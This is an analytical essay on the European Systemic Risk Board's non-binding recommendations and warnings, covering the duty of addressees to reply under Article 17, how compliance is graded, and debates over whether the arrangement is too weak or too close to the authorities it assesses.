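The procedure ends with the ESRB's notice to the Council. The ESRB cannot fine the addressee or order it to do anything. Article 17 does not require the Council to act on the notice, so national ministers may discuss the matter, press the country concerned to change course, or do nothing.

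A hearing takes place only if the General Board has published the recommendation and Parliament wants one, and the addressee takes part only if it asks to. If the recommendation is confidential, Parliament can still raise it in private. The ESRB must answer Parliament's questions without undue delay, and its Chair meets the leaders of Parliament's Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee behind closed doors at least twice a year.

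Article 17 sets no period for the reply, so the deadline comes from the recommendation itself. The *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations* (ESRB, 2016) states that only the General Board can extend it. An addressee that reports late risks a lower grade, or even a finding of non-compliance, because the assessors may not have the information they need in time.

Extensions can be long. The ESRB extended the reporting deadline for its 2019 recommendation on foreign bank branches from 31 December 2023 to 20 June 2025 (ESRB, 2026), though authorities still had to report on the original period. The assessment appeared in January 2026, more than six years after the ESRB published the recommendation.

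### A binding duty to reply, a free choice to follow

ESRB recommendations are not binding, but EU law requires addressees to reply to them. Suppose the ESRB recommends that a country limit the size of mortgages. The government can meet its legal duty by refusing and explaining its reasons, even if the ESRB thinks they are poor. It would break the law if it introduced the limit but never reported back.

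Article 17 contains no penalty for failing to reply either. The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaching EU law, and in theory could do so over a missing reply. In practice, the ESRB's assessors contact the authority and ask for the reply.

They had to do this in 2020 and 2021, when they followed up a recommendation on margin calls (demands for more collateral on financial contracts). Several addressees sent no reply, according to the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2021). Some thought another authority in their country had answered for them, and others had not realised that the recommendation was addressed to them. Some replies contained almost no information. The assessors asked the authorities concerned for the missing details, and the report mentions no formal action against anyone.

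According to its handbook, the ESRB has no formal enforcement powers, so it seeks compliance through "peer pressure" and by publishing reports on how far each addressee has complied.

### Why a warning needs no answer

Article 17 applies only to recommendations, so it does not oblige anyone to answer a warning. Yet Article 3(2)(f) gives the ESRB the task of "monitoring the follow-up to warnings and recommendations". The legislators also wrote in the recitals to the original 2010 text that the ESRB should monitor compliance with both "based on reports from addressees". They apparently expected recipients of warnings to report back, but they did not put that duty in the articles, and a recital cannot create one.

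To monitor the response to a warning, the ESRB must therefore rely on its own analysis and on data from other authorities. If it finds the response too weak, it can adopt a recommendation on the same subject, as it did for eight of the countries it had warned about housing. Those who receive a warning have no duty to reply unless the ESRB also adopts a recommendation.

### What changed in 2019

The European Union's 2019 amendment rewrote the first two paragraphs of Article 17. It also extended the duty to reply so that it covers every addressee listed in Article 16(2).

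| | 2010 wording | Wording since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reply | The ESRB and the Council | Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB |
| What an addressee must do if it has not acted | "provide adequate justification for any inaction" | "substantiate any inaction" |
| Whom the ESRB informs of an adverse decision | The addressee, the Council and, where relevant, the ESA concerned | The addressee, Parliament, the Council and the relevant ESAs |

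Under the 2010 procedure, Parliament had the right to invite the Chair to explain an adverse decision, but the ESRB had no duty to tell Parliament that it had made one. Adding Parliament to the bodies the ESRB must inform corrected this.

The change from "adequate justification" to "substantiate" is harder to interpret. To substantiate a claim normally means to support it with evidence, so the new verb could be more demanding. But the legislators also removed the word "adequate". Under the 2010 wording, an addressee that gave poor reasons had arguably breached the regulation. An addressee today could argue that giving reasons and some evidence for them fulfils its duty, whatever the ESRB thinks of their quality.

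The legislators left the old standard in Article 17(2), under which the ESRB still decides whether the addressee has failed to provide "adequate justification". The recitals do not explain the difference. The legislators most likely did not mean to change the standard, and the ESRB still described the duty as one to give adequate justification in its compliance reports of 2021 and 2023.

Since 2019 the Commission has received every addressee's reply, but the ESRB does not have to inform it of an adverse decision unless the Commission is itself the addressee. This may be an oversight, since the Commission is the institution that could propose a binding law where a recommendation has failed. The omission probably matters little in practice, because the Commission has a vote on the General Board and its representative can learn of the decision there.

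### Who judges an explanation

An assessment team of staff from the ESRB's member institutions, mostly central banks and supervisors, makes the first judgment. Under the handbook, the team should ideally include people who helped draft the recommendation. Nobody may assess their own country or institution, and at least two assessors examine each addressee. If the team considers an addressee only partly compliant, or worse, it must give the addressee a chance to provide more information, and it may then raise the grade. The Advisory Technical Committee comments on the draft report, and the General Board makes the final decision. The Secretariat then sends the report to the Council with the addressees' replies. An addressee that disagrees with the result may ask to have its objection annexed to the report.

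For public recommendations, the ESRB also publishes a summary of the report with each addressee's grade. The ESRB developed this practice itself, as Article 17 does not mention grades or require the ESRB to publish them. The published summaries give the public far more information than the confidential notices that the regulation provides for.

A country whose explanation was accepted may also have to give a new one when circumstances change. In 2019 the ESRB addressed recommendations on housing risks to six countries, and some of them later postponed measures because they did not want to restrict lending at the start of the pandemic. The assessors accepted this reason at first. In a later assessment, based on information from 2021, they saw clear evidence that housing risks were building up and no longer accepted the delay. They lowered the grades of Denmark, Finland and Sweden by one level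 each, according to the ESRB's annual report for 2021.

### How the ESAs follow up

The founding regulations of the three ESAs each impose further duties in Article 36, which applies to warnings as well as recommendations. If the ESRB addresses either to an ESA, the ESA's Board of Supervisors must discuss it at its next meeting, or sooner if necessary, and decide what to do within its powers. An ESA that does not act on a recommendation must explain its reasons to the ESRB.

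A warning therefore has more effect on an ESA than it would under Article 17 alone, because the ESA's highest decision-making body has to consider what the warning means for its work.

When the ESRB addresses a warning or recommendation to a national supervisor, Article 36 also requires the relevant ESA to use its powers, where appropriate, to make sure the supervisor follows up in good time. A supervisor that does not intend to follow a recommendation must tell the ESA's Board of Supervisors and discuss its reasons there. It must then take due account of the board's views when it reports under Article 17.

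This discussion comes before the ESRB has judged the explanation, so it may do more to change a supervisor's mind than a notice sent a year or more later. The voting members of the Board of Supervisors are mainly the heads of national supervisory authorities, who know the subject and may have received the same recommendation themselves. They may also be lenient with a colleague for the same reason. Article 36 does not make the recommendation binding, so the supervisor can still refuse after hearing the board's views.

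### A worked case: margin calls in 2020

The recommendation on margin calls led to a formal finding of non-compliance, and published documents record much of the case. Parties to derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) hand over collateral, called margin, to cover possible losses. When prices move sharply, they may have to provide much more within hours. This happened in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic began and oil prices swung widely. No large firm defaulted at an EU clearing house, a body that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, but some firms may have had trouble finding enough cash.

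The General Board responded with the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 May 2020* (2020). It had four parts, A to D. Most replies were due by 30 November 2020, and others at the end of 2021 and 2022.

Part A(4) concerned derivatives and securities loans that do not go through a clearing house. Some contracts link the amount of collateral to a firm's credit rating. A downgraded firm may suddenly have to provide much more collateral when it is least able to. The ESRB asked supervisors to seek to ensure that firms' procedures avoid such sudden increases, for example by responding to downgrades in small steps.

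For this recommendation, the General Board had suspended the handbook's detailed procedure because of the pandemic. The assessment team used a simpler procedure but kept the handbook's principles and still had to discuss low grades with the addressees. The team's 12 assessors came from the ECB, six national central banks and Poland's financial supervisor.

**Accepted reasons for not acting.** The team graded 57 authorities on part A(4) and found that 36 had taken no action but had explained this sufficiently. An authority could justify inaction by showing that it lacked the legal power to act, that it supervised no relevant firms, or that its market was too small for the risk to matter. The assessors could ask for figures to support a claim that the market was too small. They did not treat inaction as a fault in itself, and a supervisor in a small market could get as good a result by explaining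 as by acting.

The team was less satisfied with the reasons it received on another part of the recommendation. When prices move during the day, clearing houses collect cash from the losing side but often pay it to the winning side only the next morning. The ESRB wanted them to consider paying it out the same day. Clearing houses and supervisors mostly objected on operational and risk-management grounds, but the team noted that they had not substantiated these objections. Even so, no authority received an overall grade below "partially compliant" for the parts on clearing houses.

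Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, was the only authority in the report with an overall grade of "non-compliant". The grade concerned part A(4) alone. The team found Finansinspektionen "largely compliant" on the parts about clearing houses and their members.

Under the team's criteria for A(4), a supervisor was "non-compliant" if it had not provided evidence that its action led to a proper assessment of firms' contracts. The supervisor should have checked whether firms had contracts governing collateral, whether these followed an accepted procedure, and whether firms had departed from them at their own discretion. The ESRB's published summary includes the grade but not Finansinspektionen's answer or which of these checks was missing.

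The team had a separate grade, "insufficiently explained", for authorities that took no action and gave poor reasons. It did not give Finansinspektionen this grade, so the Swedish case is formally about inadequate action rather than a rejected explanation. Finansinspektionen might have received a better grade if it had taken no action and argued that the risk was small, as 36 other authorities did, although Sweden's larger financial market would have made that argument harder.

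The team's grading method also put Finansinspektionen at a disadvantage. For supervisors of clearing houses, the overall grade was a weighted average of nine elements, so a supervisor could fail completely on an element with a weight of 5% and still be graded "fully compliant" if it did everything else. A(4) was graded on its own, so results on other elements could not offset a failure there. Other authorities may also have failed individual elements, but the published tables would not show it.

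The team took account of information it received up to July 2021, and the ESRB published its summary that November, a year after the deadline. Under Article 17(2), after an adverse decision, the ESRB also had to notify Finansinspektionen, Parliament, the Council and the relevant ESAs confidentially. Under the handbook, the General Board must inform the addressee, the Council and, where relevant, the ESA concerned, even if the addressee has partly complied. The handbook doesn't list Parliament because it dates from 2016, before the amendment that added Parliament. Neither the published summary nor the ESRB's annual report for 2021 mentions a notice about Finansinspektionen, but the ESRB may well have sent one, since such notices are confidential.

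The annual report does not mention the grade either. It describes compliance with the recommendation as significant and says "only a few issues emerged", none of them important for the financial system as a whole. The Chair's only public hearing in Parliament during the year the report covers was on 1 July 2021, four months before the ESRB published the finding. So there is no sign that, up to March 2022, Parliament used its right to invite the Chair to present the decision.

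In 2023, the ESRB assessed the parts of the same recommendation that had later deadlines. Its *Summary compliance report* (2023) graded Finansinspektionen "largely compliant", but for its contribution to international discussions on margin calls, which was a different part of the recommendation from A(4). The team did not reassess A(4), although the handbook allows the General Board to order a second assessment. The public record shows no further consequences of the November 2021 finding. This is one case on a technical point, and these documents would not record any pressure that supervisors put on each other in private.

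**A legal disagreement with an ESA.** The 2023 report also shows how an explanation can reveal a legal problem. The ESRB had asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to revise the technical standards on clearing houses' stress tests so that the tests would cover the failure of any two firms that provide important services to a clearing house, such as banks that lend it cash.

ESMA agreed with the aim but replied that it had no power to do this. In its view, the underlying EU law required clearing houses to consider only the failure of the two clearing members to which they had the largest exposures, and a technical standard could not go further than the law.

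After consulting the ESRB's lawyers, the assessment team disagreed with ESMA and read the law as setting a minimum, to which ESMA could add. Even so, it graded ESMA "largely compliant" because ESMA had taken other steps towards the same goal. In December 2022 the Commission proposed changing the law so that the tests would also take account of firms that provide clearing houses with liquidity, which would remove ESMA's objection. The team could not impose its reading of the law, but both positions were now on record and the legislators could settle the question.

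### The emergency warning to the Council

Under Article 3(2)(e), the ESRB can send the Council a confidential warning about a possible emergency. The 2010 recitals describe two stages. If the ESRB detects a risk that could seriously threaten financial markets or the stability of the financial system, it should promptly inform the Council. If it then determines that an emergency may arise, it should contact the Council again and provide an assessment.

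Article 17 does not apply to this warning. If the Council decides not to declare an emergency, it need not tell the ESRB why.

Unlike an ordinary recommendation, a declaration allows the ESAs to require national supervisors to take specific measures, under Article 18 of the ESAs' founding regulations. If a supervisor fails to comply, an ESA can in certain cases address a binding decision directly to a financial firm. The ESRB gives no orders itself, but its warning can prompt the Council to make a declaration, and no other ESRB measure can lead so directly to binding decisions.

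An emergency warning is confidential from the start, whereas the General Board decides case by case whether to publish an ordinary warning. An emergency warning also does not have to be copied to Parliament, the Commission or the ESAs, because that rule covers only warnings and recommendations issued under Article 3(2)(c) and (d). The legislators probably feared that a leak would bring on the crisis by causing depositors and investors to rush to withdraw their money.

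The General Board can apparently adopt an emergency warning by the same simple majority as an ordinary one, since Article 10 makes no exception for it.

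## The case that a duty to explain is enough

The ESRB can press an authority for an answer but cannot make it act. Its defenders see this as a strength. They argue that a body relying on persuasion can comment on any risk and meets less resistance than one that gives orders.

### Why the Commission chose reputation over orders

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) was the first draft of the ESRB's founding regulation. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission called the ESRB a "reputational" body, whose senior members would influence policymakers and supervisors through moral authority. Its legitimacy was to come from independent judgement, good analysis and clear conclusions. The Commission cited the wide scope and sensitivity of the ESRB's work as reasons for withholding binding powers, but did not develop either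 reason.

The ESRB may comment on anything in the financial system that could create systemic risk. If it could also give orders, it could overrule every financial supervisor in the EU and, on a subject such as mortgage lending, elected governments too. Legislators probably would not have given one body both such a broad remit and the power to enforce its views.

A public statement that banks are weak is sensitive because it can frighten depositors and cause the failures it warns of. The Commission noted that publishing a recommendation might speed up action but might also cause markets to react badly, so it wanted the General Board to decide case by case whether to publish.

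The Commission argued that recommendations "cannot be simply ignored", because an addressee that disagreed would have to explain its reasons properly. The Council would also receive copies. The Commission anticipated the suspicion that national ministers would use these copies to weaken the text, and said the purpose of sending them was to increase the "moral pressure" on the addressee.

The Commission also proposed letting a simple majority adopt a recommendation and any member demand a vote on a draft at any time. Parliament and the Council later raised the threshold to two-thirds. A simple majority is easier to defend when the recommendation is not binding, because an outvoted country can still decline and give its reasons. If recommendations had been orders, governments would probably have insisted on a veto.

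### The arguments after a decade of practice

In 2024 the ESRB's High-Level Group defended the design based on experience. Olli Rehn, governor of the Bank of Finland and the ESRB's First Vice-Chair, led the group, and all four members were judging an institution they helped to run.

They argued that non-binding measures let the ESRB respond to a wide range of risks without waiting for new legislation. For example, the pandemic threw markets into turmoil in March 2020, and by the end of May the ESRB had adopted recommendations on investment funds and margin calls. By comparison, the 2019 amendment to the ESRB's own regulation took about two years to pass.

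However, a quick recommendation does not guarantee a quick remedy. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended a reform of money market funds, which investors use to hold cash for short periods. More than four years later, the European Parliament (2026) was still calling on the Commission to reform the rules in line with the ESRB's recommendations. Defenders of the duty to explain could reply that binding powers would not have helped, since no EU agency can order Parliament and the Council to pass a law.

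The group also thought that majority voting and the duty to explain counteract "inaction bias", the tendency of authorities to put off unpopular measures. A limit on mortgages immediately stops some households from borrowing as much as they want, while nobody can see the crisis it prevents. The group observed that the longer such a policy succeeds, the less willing people are to accept its downsides. Under the ESRB's rules, a country that prefers to wait cannot block a recommendation alone, and after adoption it has to defend its inaction in writing.

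The group acknowledged that in practice the General Board generally decides by consensus, and warned that the desire for consensus can reduce the ESRB's risk assessments to the "lowest common denominator". It relied on the Secretariat to provide an impartial view when members favour their own countries. The possibility of a vote still gives a lone opponent a reason to compromise.

A national authority that expects a recommendation may also act early to avoid the embarrassment of receiving one, in which case the ESRB achieves more than is visible from its published measures. An authority that already wants to act but faces political obstacles may welcome a recommendation as support. For example, if a central bank wants to limit mortgages but the finance minister fears the reaction of first-time buyers, the bank can point out that the ESRB has recommended the limit and that the country will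 have to justify a refusal.

The group gave no example of such a case, but it said that the general warning of 2022 helped policymakers and supervisors push through necessary reforms. It conceded that the warning's effect is difficult to quantify. If an authority complies with a recommendation that it wanted all along, the recommendation may still have changed the outcome.

### The compliance figures

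The group's main evidence is the grades in the ESRB's compliance reports. By late 2024 assessment teams had covered 24 recommendations, with these results:

| Result | Share of grades |
|---|---|
| Complied | 61% |
| Largely complied | 16% |
| Partially complied | 3% |
| Took no action but explained this sufficiently | 20% |

The group found only one case of non-compliance, the Swedish one on margin calls, which is too small a share to appear in the percentages. Frank Dierick, writing for Financial Forum, also described compliance as very high, and attributed this to the ESRB's membership, the possibility of publication and the duty to explain.

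The group counted every grade for every addressee as one observation, so a recommendation sent to 90 authorities could count 90 times as much as one sent only to the Commission. The group used the overall grade for some recommendations and the grade for a single part of others. The percentages describe how addressees usually respond, but they don't measure how many of the risks behind the 24 recommendations became smaller.

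According to the ESRB's annual report for 2025, assessment teams completed three more assessments between April 2025 and March 2026, on two recommendations:

| Request | Addressees | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange information on foreign bank branches | Authorities in 30 countries, and the ECB | 28 "fully compliant", 3 "inaction sufficiently explained" |
| Remove legal obstacles to that exchange | Commission | "Fully compliant" |
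| Issue guidelines for the exchange and monitor it | European Banking Authority | "Fully compliant" |
| Prepare a joint EU response to major cyber incidents | ESAs | "Largely compliant" |
| Identify obstacles to that joint response | ESAs | "Largely compliant" |

The teams did find shortcomings in the resources and readiness of the joint framework for cyber incidents, which the ESRB had wanted to be operational by January 2025. They also noted that the ESAs' later report on obstacles had limits. The ESRB published that last assessment in June 2026.

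### How inaction can earn full marks

The ESRB's 2019 recommendation on branches shows how broad the grade "fully compliant" can be. A branch is part of a foreign bank, not a separate local company, so the authorities where it operates may know little about the bank behind it. The ESRB asked national authorities to exchange information about such branches when they needed it for macroprudential purposes, and to sign cooperation agreements where useful.

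The ESRB's January 2026 compliance report records only two exchanges of information purely for macroprudential purposes, involving four of the 31 addressees. The other 27 had neither made nor received a request, and the assessment team graded their inaction as sufficiently explained. Yet 24 of those 27 received the overall grade "fully compliant".

Under the ESRB's handbook, full compliance and sufficiently explained inaction both score 1. The assessment team weighted the exchange of information at two-thirds and the agreements at one-third. An authority that sufficiently explained its inaction on the exchange and had signed an agreement therefore scored 1 overall, which counts as "fully compliant". It would have received "inaction sufficiently explained" only if it had explained its inaction on both parts.

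The agreements were not specifically about macroprudential policy. The team gave credit for them even when an authority had not mentioned them in its reply, and it had no concrete evidence that anyone had used them to exchange macroprudential information about branches.

The European Banking Authority was graded in the same way. The ESRB had asked it to issue guidelines, and this request counted for 70% of the grade. It issued none, but its explanation earned full marks on that part. Its monitoring earned 0.75 on the remaining 30%, which brought the total to 0.925, above the 0.9 threshold for "fully compliant".

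One of its reasons for not issuing guidelines was that authorities rarely exchanged information of this kind. But an earlier assessment, from 2021, had listed the lack of guidelines as one cause of the small number of exchanges.

Defenders can reasonably point out that the recommendation was meant to ensure that authorities had the information they needed, and almost all said they already received enough through existing cooperation between supervisors. Only half had identified any branch that mattered for financial stability. The assessment team agreed that guidelines might have duplicated existing rules. A binding order could have forced the European Banking Authority to write the guidelines anyway, whereas the duty to explain let everyone drop a request that no longer seemed useful.

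That reply depends on what the authorities said about themselves. Under the team's criteria, an authority could justify not asking for information just by saying that it had all it needed. The High-Level Group made its count before this assessment but used the same grading scale, so its 61% may include authorities that did little of what the ESRB asked.

### Who writes the requests and who grades the answers

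The five assessors in the branch case came from the central banks of Croatia, Greece, Norway, Poland and Portugal. None of them graded their own country, but all five countries were addressees, and all five were graded "fully compliant". According to the ESRB (2025), the team for the first cyber assessment had six members and the team for the second had four.

Under the handbook, the same expert group from member institutions in principle drafts a recommendation and later assesses compliance with it. Where possible, the institution that chaired the drafting should also nominate the chair of the assessment. Outside consultants may carry out an assessment only in exceptional circumstances. The assessors rely mainly on the addressees' own reports, though they may use other information.

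An outside assessor might have been stricter in the branch case. Eight of the 33 addressees, including the Commission and the European Banking Authority, had not submitted their reports when the team began work. The team initially gave several grades below "partially compliant", asked those addressees for more information, and then raised each of those grades.

The dialogue exists to fill gaps in the information, so higher grades afterward are not in themselves evidence of leniency. The assessors also checked the replies against each other. When one authority reported sending information and the other did not report receiving it, they asked the second authority what had happened. They found that several of these exchanges had served ordinary supervision and refused to count them. Colleagues who do the same work are well placed to notice this kind of discrepancy.

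The way recommendations are drafted makes high compliance weaker evidence that a duty to explain is enough. Central banks and supervisors help to write recommendations that they or their colleagues must later answer, and the General Board must approve the text. Members can remove a demand that too many of them would refuse. High compliance may therefore mean that the ESRB persuades its addressees or that it seldom asks for anything they strongly oppose, and the grades cannot show which.

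Defenders see the addressees' involvement as an advantage. People who know the work are less likely to ask for something impractical, and an authority may take a request more seriously if it helped to shape it. Defenders can also point to the housing cases, in which the General Board publicly criticised many of its members' own countries.

### The record on housing

The High-Level Group also pointed to the 18 countries warned about housing, all of which tightened their policies. The ESRB later judged that only eight had done enough, and by late 2024 it had sent recommendations to eight of the other ten. The total was still eight in July 2025, when the deputy head of the Secretariat spoke to a European Parliament committee.

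These results support part of the defence. In June 2019 the ESRB sent recommendations to countries that were still not doing enough after its 2016 warnings, so it was willing to increase the pressure on its own members. But a warning alone led to sufficient measures in fewer than half of the countries it had warned.

It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed, because the group did not compare the 18 countries with similar ones that received no warning. In the year to March 2026, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia, which had all received housing warnings, announced increases in the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in normal times and can use in a downturn. Cyprus, Greece, Poland and Spain also announced increases, though the ESRB had never warned them about housing. The comparison is rough because the buffer covers lending in general, but it shows that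 authorities often tighten their rules without a warning.

A fair comparison of warned and unwarned countries would be hard to construct. The ESRB chose the countries to warn after examining housing markets across the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Countries without a warning mostly had smaller risks or stronger policies, so they had less reason to tighten policy. Defenders can reasonably say that the missing comparison doesn't prove the warnings had no effect.

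National measures can also change after the ESRB has judged them. The ESRB warned Austria in 2016, and in 2019 it saw no need for a further warning or a recommendation. Austria introduced binding limits on mortgages in June 2022, including a maximum loan of 90% of the property's value, but made them non-binding from July 2025. Some loosening is reasonable when risks fall. Germany halved an extra capital requirement on home loans in May 2025 because its housing market had stabilised, and the ESRB adjusted its recommendation to match.

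### Early action is hard to observe

If an authority acts early because it fears a recommendation, the ESRB has no reason to issue one. The public record then looks the same as if the risk had faded by itself or the ESRB had missed it. The threat of a recommendation may work, but a small number of recommendations cannot confirm that it does. Better evidence would be internal papers or interviews in which officials say they acted to avoid a recommendation.

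The threat of a recommendation also works only if authorities can anticipate one. The High-Level Group found that the ESRB's risk ratings had changed little between early 2018 and mid-2024, and it asked what would lead the ESRB to raise or lower a rating. Outsiders would therefore struggle to predict the next recommendation from the ratings.

Few outsiders follow the ESRB's work. The group reported that the ESRB's quarterly press releases averaged 354 views from outside the ECB, and that its 2022 annual report had 294 in a year, while the ECB's financial stability review had 7,077 in about five months. These figures leave out visitors who declined cookies, but they suggest that the wider public puts little pressure on addressees.

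However, national authorities can often tell without the website when their colleagues are losing patience, because they have seats on the ESRB's committees, help to draft its measures and discuss its risk assessments every quarter. These close ties make the compliance grades less convincing, but they also make it more plausible that the prospect of a recommendation prompts authorities to act early.

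## The case that the ESRB is too weak and too close to its addressees

The same close ties worry the ESRB's critics. In their view, central bankers and supervisors run the body that is meant to criticise them, and it can do little when one of them refuses to listen. Even before the ESRB existed, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had a similar suspicion. In *The Committee's Opinion on proposals for European financial supervision* (2009), it raised the possibility of a "toothless talking shop" that would duplicate work being done elsewhere.

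Two law professors, Eilís Ferran of Cambridge and Kern Alexander of Zurich, examined this charge while the EU was setting up the ESRB. In *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?* (2011), the long version of a 2010 article, they rejected the idea that a body without formal powers must be ineffective. International financial standards are almost entirely soft law, yet countries adopt them, partly because the International Monetary Fund (IMF) measures countries against them. But they also described several ways the ESRB could fail, and much of the later criticism is similar.

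### A refusal costs little

When the ESRB rejects an explanation, it can notify other institutions but has no further powers. Ferran and Alexander found that the IMF's persuasion works least well on powerful countries, which are unlikely to need its money. The ESRB has no money to withhold from anyone, so it has less leverage than the IMF even over small countries.

The remaining tool is publicity, which Ferran and Alexander expected the ESRB to hesitate to use, for fear that naming anyone would unsettle markets. Publication might then become rare, which would reinforce the caution. This did not happen with recommendations, of which the ESRB had published seven by August 2014, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014). But it published no warnings until 2016.

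The ESRB had issued two confidential warnings during the euro area's debt crisis. The High-Level Group on the ESRB Review's *Contribution to the Review of the ESRB* (2013) describes them as letters to heads of state and finance ministers in July and September 2011. The second told them that the crisis was systemic, which they almost certainly knew by then. The group explained that the ESRB had avoided further warnings because markets were already nervous and other institutions were sending similar messages.

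Ferran and Alexander also saw a danger in the ESRB's legal support, such as the duty to reply and the ESAs' duty to follow up. Because its measures have legal effects for others, the ESRB may have to work as formally and cautiously as a regulator, even though it depends on others for enforcement. They warned that the ESRB could end up "neither fish nor fowl", without the flexibility of an informal body or the power of a formal one.

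Sylvie Goulard, who steered the founding regulation through the European Parliament, noted in February 2010 that the ESRB had no binding powers and that "perhaps it needs to go further". Few people have proposed how it could do so. The European Commission received 137 responses when it consulted on the ESRB in 2013. A few respondents had reservations about act or explain, and some regretted that addressees did not follow recommendations more thoroughly. According to the Commission, none made a concrete proposal for binding powers, given the legal complexity.

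Ferran and Alexander explain that EU case law restricts the powers legislators can give to an agency. On the usual reading, an agency cannot take decisions that require it to choose between conflicting public interests, exercise political discretion or carry out complex economic assessments. Setting a limit on mortgages involves all three. Some scholars think this reading is out of date, but either way the ESRB avoids the problem because it only advises.

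Binding powers might not prevent inaction either. For banks in the banking union, the ECB can already impose stricter capital measures than a national authority has chosen. Officials have called this power a safeguard against inaction at national level. Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, asks whether sharing the right to act is enough to cure inaction. An authority with the power to act must still decide to use it, and inaction bias can affect that decision too. Schammo adds that waiting is sometimes sensible, for instance when the state of the economy will soon be clearer. This makes it harder to judge whether the ESRB is being weak or prudent when it holds back.

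### Addressees help to decide

The General Board has no recusal rule, so governors can vote on recommendations addressed to their own central banks. Many respondents in 2013 complained of a "national bias" in its decisions. The European Commission's *Effect Analysis* (2017), a staff document accompanying its proposal to amend the ESRB's founding regulation, accepted that national perspectives dominate the General Board. It added that the ESRB had no forum for examining risks from a purely European point of view.

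The ECB has the most obvious conflict of interest. In 2013 the High-Level Group on the ESRB Review saw that the ECB would soon supervise banks and so could become an addressee, and called this "the major issue" among possible conflicts of interest. Since 2019 the ECB has been an addressee while its President permanently chairs the ESRB. The ECB also pays for the Secretariat and appoints its head. If the General Board considers recommending that the ECB supervise banks more strictly, the ECB's President will chair the discussion and a Secretariat staffed by the ECB will prepare it.

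In 2017 the Commission's staff called this concern legitimate "to some extent" but still wanted the ECB's President to chair the ESRB. They reasoned that the ESRB depends on peer pressure because its powers are not binding, and that the President's authority gives its work weight. By this argument, the ESRB's weakness is a reason to keep it close to its most powerful addressee.

Insiders also wrote both of the ESRB's reviews of itself. The 2013 group consisted of the ECB's Vice-President and the chairs of the ESRB's two advisory committees, and the 2024 group also came from the ESRB's senior ranks.

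Defenders can answer that each governor has only one of 37 votes, and that the General Board needs people who know the national systems. A general recusal rule would also be unworkable. The recommendation on foreign bank branches, for example, went to authorities in 30 countries. If every governor from an EU country had to abstain, at most ten voters would remain, short of the quorum of 25.

That objection does not apply to recommendations about a few named countries. If eight governors recused themselves, 29 voters would remain, enough for a quorum. A recusal rule limited to such cases would answer much of the criticism with few drawbacks, though it would not stop governors from sparing each other in the hope of similar treatment later. The Commission's staff discussed the General Board's composition at length in 2017 but did not consider recusal.

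### A large board of central bankers

Ferran and Alexander counted 65 voting and non-voting members on the General Board, compared with 15 on its American counterpart, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. They did not think size alone was decisive. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also had more than 60 members, and observers had welcomed its expansion.

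They were more troubled by the dominance of central banks, and they collected several versions of this criticism:

- The economist Willem Buiter told the Treasury Committee that central bankers lack the political legitimacy to trade economic goals against political ones. He wanted finance ministries and elected officials to make such decisions.
- Anne Sibert, also an economist, criticised the lack of diversity among the members.
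- Other critics feared a conflict between stable prices, which are a central bank's usual goal, and a stable financial system. An interest rate that suits the first may harm the second.
- An association of large financial firms questioned whether insurance and securities markets had enough representation.

People who have spent their careers inside a system may also not see what is wrong with it. The three scientists on the General Board are supposed to help, but Ferran and Alexander doubted that they would add much variety, since the ESRB's Chair and Steering Committee effectively control who joins the scientific committee.

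These critics expected a board of this kind to act late or mildly, and the ESRB's early history gives them some support. The High-Level Group on the ESRB Review admitted in 2013 that measures took so long to prepare that the ESRB would probably miss the risk or respond when it was already materialising. The duty to inform the Council before publication added about three weeks by itself. The group also thought it was to some extent inevitable that the ESRB would avoid controversial subjects at first. Its example was forbearance, in which supervisors allow weak banks to put off recognising their losses. This was among the most important questions in European banking during the debt crisis. The scientific committee published a report on it in July 2012, but none of the General Board's first recommendations was about forbearance.

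The ESRB did not ask the Council to declare an emergency in 2011 or 2012. Its members worried that market participants would find out, and they were unsure what extra powers a declaration would give the ESAs. Neither the Commission nor the ESAs asked for one, so central bankers were not the only ones who hesitated.

The group defended this period by arguing that the ESRB had sped up national action, and that in "some or most countries" authorities would otherwise not have acted at all. It gave no evidence for this. It also listed three subjects on which the ESRB had considered and rejected a measure: the sale of complex financial products to ordinary savers, low interest rates, and a Hungarian plan to convert foreign-currency loans. It wrote that in each case the risk had turned out not to be systemic enough or the authorities had already dealt with it.

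By 2017 the Commission's staff took a milder view. They agreed that a board this large could not decide quickly, but saw no sign that this had been a major impediment, because the ESRB mostly gave guidance, for which careful analysis mattered more than speed. They took the bias towards banking more seriously. Many central banks also supervise banks, which may give them conflicting objectives, and most macroprudential measures apply only to banks. The ESRB has since extended its work to subjects such as stablecoins and AI.

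It is hard to say whether a smaller or more varied board would have done better, because nobody has made the comparison and the American council differs from the ESRB in too many other ways to provide one. Buiter's remedy also has a drawback, since finance ministers have more to fear from an unpopular limit on mortgages than central bankers do.

### A small Secretariat with many tasks

In 2010 the ECB created 58 full-time posts to support the ESRB, 22 in the Secretariat and 36 elsewhere in the ECB. Three years later the High-Level Group found the Secretariat overstretched and doubted that its resources were viable in the long run. The group could not always tell what the other 36 posts contributed. National central banks and other members supplied the equivalent of at least 14 more people through working groups.

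The small Secretariat adds to the problem of closeness, because if the ESRB lacks its own analysts, it has to borrow them from the authorities it may criticise. In 2017 the Commission's staff suggested that Secretariat staff chair more of the working groups, to reduce the influence of particular countries' experience on the work. They also noted high staff turnover, but thought the Secretariat had performed well overall.

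The tasks that other EU laws have given the ESRB add to the workload. In its December 2025 proposal to the Commission, the ESRB scored each of these tasks from 1 to 4 for its importance to the financial system. It estimated that dropping or streamlining about 30 of them, mostly those with low scores, would free about two full-time posts, and that changes to its internal procedures would free almost one more.

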